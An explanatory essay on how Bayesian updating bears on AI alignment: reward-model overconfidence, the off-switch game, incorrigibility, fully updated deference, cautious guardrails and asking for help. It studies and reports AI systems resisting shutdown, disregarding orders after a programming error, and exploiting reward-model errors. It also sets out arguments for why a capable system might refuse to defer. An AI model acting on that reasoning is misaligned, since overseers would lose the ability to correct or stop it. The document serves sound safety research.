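With little data, the two methods can give very different answers. If one answer beats another in all three of their comparisons, maximum likelihood makes the score difference infinite. A Bayesian whose prior for the difference is a bell curve with standard deviation 1 finds a difference of 0.88 most probable, which gives the winner a 71% chance of winning the next comparison. Developers can prevent infinite scores by penalising large weights. Penalising squared weights has the same effect as giving the weights a bell-shaped prior and keeping only the most probable setting.

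Modern reward models have billions of weights, often far more than the number of comparisons in their training data, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. The setting that training reaches depends partly on the random starting point. Little about this case follows from the theorems for models with a small, fixed number of parameters, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

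Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran such experiments in 2022. A large reward model replaced the human raters, so the researchers knew the true scores. Reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance at predicting which answers the large model preferred, whatever their size. With more comparisons, the fitted models became more accurate, and a system trained on them could reach higher true scores. But when the researchers pushed the system further towards answers that the fitted model scored highly, the true scores eventually fell.

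An ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately, restores some of the missing uncertainty. Where its members disagree, the data probably don't determine the scores. In linear regression with normally distributed errors, an ensemble can reproduce the exact posterior if each member starts from its own random draw from the prior and trains on data with fresh noise added. Ensembles of language models approximate the posterior less accurately, because their members usually share most of their training.

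Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when the members differed from the first stage of training onwards, but systems trained using them still learned to exploit errors that all the members shared. Models of the salad lover who reaches for pastry out of habit would also share an error. Ten models, each fitted to its own 1,000 lunches, would estimate that the value of pastry exceeds that of salad by about 0.85, give or take 0.07. Their agreement would look like strong evidence, even though all ten would have the preference backwards.

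### Errors that exact inference would not remove

An exact Bayesian with the same hypotheses and data would not let its beliefs drift in response to data it made up, react to the order of independent observations or become more confident just by thinking longer. Language models make these errors because they only approximate Bayesian updating, and the results with reasoning models and code suggest that developers can remove much of the error. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that even older models updated on coin tosses in a broadly Bayesian way, and that most of their deviations came from poor priors. A poor prior would also mislead an exact Bayesian, but enough tosses correct such a prior unless it excludes the truth.

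Qiu and colleagues also tested the flight assistants with 500 real people, who stated their preferences and then chose flights. All the assistants, including the exact Bayesian, were less accurate than with simulated travellers because the participants' choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The exact Bayesian treated each choice as the person's favourite flight, so a careless choice could count heavily against their true preferences. The language models trained to imitate it did better than it did, with updating that was less exact but also less sensitive to noise in the choices.

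More accurate updating would therefore not help a learner whose model of humans leaves out the pastry habit. If the only hypotheses are "prefers pastry" and "prefers salad", a learner that forgot half of 100 lunches would typically reach odds of about 20 million to 1 for the false belief, while an exact Bayesian would reach 5 × 10^14 to 1. Exact inference also wouldn't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same choices, or let a reward model detect two groups of raters when the comparisons don't show them.

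## Acting on beliefs that may have converged to the wrong answer

If a system is certain that a salad lover wants pastry, the harm it does depends on whether the person can still stop it. Russell and others have argued that a machine has a reason to let people stop it as long as it is unsure what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this argument into a small game.

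### Why an uncertain system accepts the off switch

A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot wants what is best for the person but doesn't know U, which may be negative. It can act at once or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. If the person allows exactly the actions that are good for them, then

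E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the better of the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns positive probability to both U > 0 and U < 0.

For example, suppose a canteen system is 90% sure that pastry would be 1 unit better for a diner than salad, and that the other 10% of the time it would be 1 unit worse. Ordering pastry without asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Asking first is worth 0.9, because the diner will refuse the pastry if it is the worse choice. If the system's confidence is p instead of 90%, where p is at least one half, asking is worth 1 − p more than not asking.

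This advantage disappears as the belief becomes more certain. Take the lunch learner with a nearly flat prior, and a diner who has pastry at 70% of lunches but always answers correctly when asked. The learner expects to gain about 0.037 by asking after ten lunches, and about 0.000003 after 100. These numbers depend only on the learner's posterior, so they are the same for a pastry lover as for a salad lover whose habit the model leaves out. Asking the salad lover once would reveal the mistake, but after 100 lunches the learner has no reason to ask if the question takes even a moment of the diner's attention.

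Human error further weakens the incentive to defer. If the diner in the first example gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth p − e, which is better than ordering without asking only if e is less than 1 − p. The system defers only if it thinks the diner is less likely to be wrong than the system itself. Suppose it starts with even odds and assumes that diners choose the worse food 30% of the time. After seeing the diner choose pastries twice in a row, it is 84% sure that pastries are the better food, and it stops deferring.

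Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. They also warn designers against keeping a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In their simulations, the extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

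The philosopher Sven Neth thinks human error undermines the purpose of the game. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant that may book a hotel for its owner, Alice. The assistant believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. Booking without asking is better if her answers are misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. At 2%, the assistant would be willing to listen to her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

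Neth accepts that a system shouldn't defer to somebody who is probably mistaken, provided the system's prior is reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying human values correctly, and now they have to specify the prior correctly, which is presumably as hard. Neth adds that the value of asking depends on the system being certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and that a system that can only approximate the rule shouldn't be certain of this.

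### When the belief is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of how a programming error can make a system disregard a person's orders. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, generalizes the off-switch game. In the example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system count the −50 as +54. The system then prefers the risky action whatever it believes about the unknown fact and whatever the person orders.

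The error coincides with the bad outcome in 5% of cases, and the average loss of 2.5 is more than the 2 that the person can gain at best. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates a higher expected payoff from ignoring it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can again expect to gain 0.9, but only if the system can't avoid the situations where the switch works. Carey notes that an erroneous prior can cause the same failures.

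Carey also finds a gap in an earlier proposal for detecting a wrong model. Under that proposal, the system obeys orders for a trial period, checks how well it predicted them, and keeps obeying permanently if it predicted badly. But a system that registers a good action and a bad one as the same action will predict the orders perfectly, pass the test, and then carry out the bad action.

Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if a system can tamper with its own rewards, no single reward function can guarantee all five standard requirements for a system that accepts correction. The paper instead ranks separate safety rewards strictly above the task reward. Both proposals reduce how much depends on the system's beliefs about human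 values.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has raised an objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, that applies even without a programming error. Suppose a system has two equally probable accounts of what people want, and no action satisfies both. Acting on either one achieves, on average, 50% of what is possible. If people would achieve 60% by themselves, the system should let them switch it off. But if it stays on and observes people until it knows which account is right, it can then achieve 100%. A capable system can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about U.

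If one of the two accounts is true, people would benefit from the system staying on. The danger is that both are wrong. Scott Alexander's post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so it asks people which they prefer and then makes the paperclips.

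The problem also remains if the learner stays uncertain and no evidence can resolve the uncertainty. The learner that was stuck at 75% for "wants pastry" and 25% for "wants salad, but has the habit" knows that seeing more lunches won't change these odds. If it also thinks the habit affects what the diner says when asked, it will learn nothing by asking, so it will order pastry.

In replies included in Alexander's post, Russell argues that continuing to observe people is also an action, so the system should ask permission to do it unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless. He says a learner with a weak prior would converge gradually and act cautiously in the meantime. It could become certain of terrible values only if its designers had given all the alternatives a probability of zero. If the prior excluded people's true values but included values close enough to give them 99.9% of the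 benefit, he thinks they would probably be far better off than without the system.

Yudkowsky answered that a system stops exploring once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He also believes that any learning rule anyone can currently state would end up far from human values. Alexander concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

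Consistency theory supports Yudkowsky on that narrower point. The learner whose human model left out the pastry habit became certain of the wrong preference, although its prior included the right one. So a broad prior over values isn't enough, and Russell's condition is too narrow. But the theory doesn't show that every learning rule must end far from human values. Russell's 99.9% argument is incomplete without a reason to expect that small errors in the human model cause only small losses. Hong and colleagues could prove something like this only under restrictive conditions.

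### Judging actions by a cautious theory

A system can also allow for its own errors by judging each action using a theory more pessimistic than its best guess. Bengio and colleagues suggest doing this in a guardrail, a check that blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high.

Suppose a canteen wants to serve a new dish, and three theories disagree about the risk that it makes a diner ill.

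| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

The ordinary Bayesian estimate is the sum of the products, 3.6%. When the data are independent draws from one distribution, Bengio and colleagues instead use the risk under the theory with the largest product, which here is theory B's 20%. They prove that, with probability 1 under the true distribution, this estimate is never below the true risk once enough data has been observed.

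From some point on, the true theory has the highest posterior probability. So if another theory has a larger product of posterior probability and predicted risk, its predicted risk must be higher than the true theory's.

For dependent data, the guardrail uses the highest risk predicted by any theory in a plausible set. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. In the canteen example, the guardrail keeps theories A and B when α = 5%, and again estimates the risk at 20%. Lowering α to 0.5% adds C to the set and raises the estimate to 90%.

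If α is less than d times the prior probability of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − d under the true distribution, the set contains the truth at every step, so the estimate is never below the true risk. This guarantee follows from the supermartingale bound, so it holds even if the system's own actions influence the data.

Both guarantees require the truth to have positive prior probability. The proof for independent data fails for uncountable sets of theories, a case for which Bengio and colleagues cite Freedman and Diaconis. If the truth is missing from the set, then by Berk's theorem a guardrail for independent data would track the risk predicted by the closest theories, which may be much lower than the real risk.

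The researchers tested the guardrails on a bandit, a simulated slot machine with several arms. Each of its ten arms had a known list of ten digits, each 0 or 1, and a hidden list of the same length determined the rewards. An arm's average reward was the number of places where both lists had a 1, and each pull added random noise. The agent started by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely and could pull up to 25 times. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the agent had to balance high rewards against the risk of an explosion. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

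With α close to 1, the guardrail for dependent data rarely blocked anything, and the agent died often. It usually earned more reward, but under the most permissive limit on risk, 10% per pull, it died so early that its reward fell. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so deaths and rewards were both low. Intermediate values performed about as well as the ordinary Bayesian estimate, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The assumptions of the guardrail for independent data didn't hold here, and it was about as cautious as the guardrail for dependent data with a low α.

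A guardrail that knew the true hidden list allowed almost no deaths under strict limits but many under the 10% limit, because small risks add up over repeated pulls. If every pull has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is about 93%.

The theorem guarantees very little when α is large, which makes the guardrail less cautious. Each list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the risk. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. They also warn that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk a trained estimator underestimates.

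### Asking for help when plausible models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses the same kind of plausible set to decide when a system should ask for help. The learner tries to act as a particular person would. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to that action. It takes each action with that probability and, with the remaining probability, asks the person to choose.

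For example, suppose a diner picks either pastry or salad, and one plausible model gives pastry a 70% probability while the other gives it 30%. The lowest probability across the two models is 30% for each dish, so the learner orders each one at 30% of lunches and asks at the other 40%. Once the second model drops out of the set, the learner orders pastry 70% of the time and salad 30%, and no longer asks.

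As long as the true model is in the set, the learner is never more likely to take an action by itself than the person would be. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that model's prior probability. They also prove that the learner's probability of asking tends to zero, and that events which would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the learner. These results hold however the surroundings change, and nobody has to reset them. However, as an event becomes less likely under the person, the bound on its probability under the learner falls much more slowly.

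In the toy example, an employee of a travel agency chooses restaurants for three demanding clients, and the learner considers about half a million models of this employee. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with a recommendation required in about three of every eight steps, the learner asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left.

The salad lover with the pastry habit would be better off with this learner than with one that had inferred the wrong values, because it would order pastry at 70% of lunches, as the person does, instead of every day. It only needs to predict choices, so it doesn't have to decide between two equally good explanations of them. But it will never improve on the person's choices, and improving on them was the reason for learning values. Cohen and colleagues name two other weaknesses. The set of models must include the true one, and designers have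 to estimate the true model's prior probability to choose α.

A newer method, from Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues' *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), doesn't need a posterior. The agent asks a mentor when a situation is unlike any it has seen. The method assumes the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. Some help of this kind is necessary if mistakes can be permanent, because an untried action might lead to lasting success or lasting disaster, and the agent alone can't find out which without taking the risk.

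Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average loss compared with the mentor tends to zero, as does the share of steps at which it asks for help. But the bound on the average loss shrinks very slowly when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps if situations are described by one number, and about 4 million times as many if they are described by ten. The agent also needs a good measure of similarity, since it won't ask about a dangerous situation that looks familiar.

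### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues at the AI safety organisation LawZero and elsewhere argued for a system that only makes predictions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they propose training it to approximate the Bayesian posterior for statements in ordinary language. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system treats a claim as evidence to explain. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. If this works, the predictor will have no goal of its own that would give it a reason to resist being switched off.

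Separate code decides what to do with the predictions. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of harm too much compared with giving no answer. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions. The researchers argue that such predictors are rare among those that fit the training objective equally well, and that training has no direct reason to favour them. They prove that

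probability of obtaining a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of fit before training, and C limits how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The researchers argue that both numbers should be small for harms that take a lot of coordination, but haven't measured either in a real system.

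The guarantee is relative to the posterior, which may differ from the truth. Suppose an ingredient makes 20% of diners ill, but the data don't reflect this and the risk under the posterior is 0.1%. A predictor that matches the posterior exactly counts as safe under the theorem, and the code that checks its answers would let the canteen serve the dish. More computing power would not correct the error, because it only brings predictors closer to the posterior.

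Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior identifies the relevant dangers. The safety argument also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or manipulated priors or data. It doesn't show that an agent built around the predictor would be safe, or that several predictors would be safe together.

What people want is especially hard to check. The paper treats people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the predictor can at best infer their probabilities. With the same prior and lunch records as the learner that was stuck at 75%, an ideal predictor would report a 75% chance that the diner wants pastry, however many lunches it had seen. From that report, the canteen would at least know that it might be wrong about what the diner wants, but only if the prior had included the habit.
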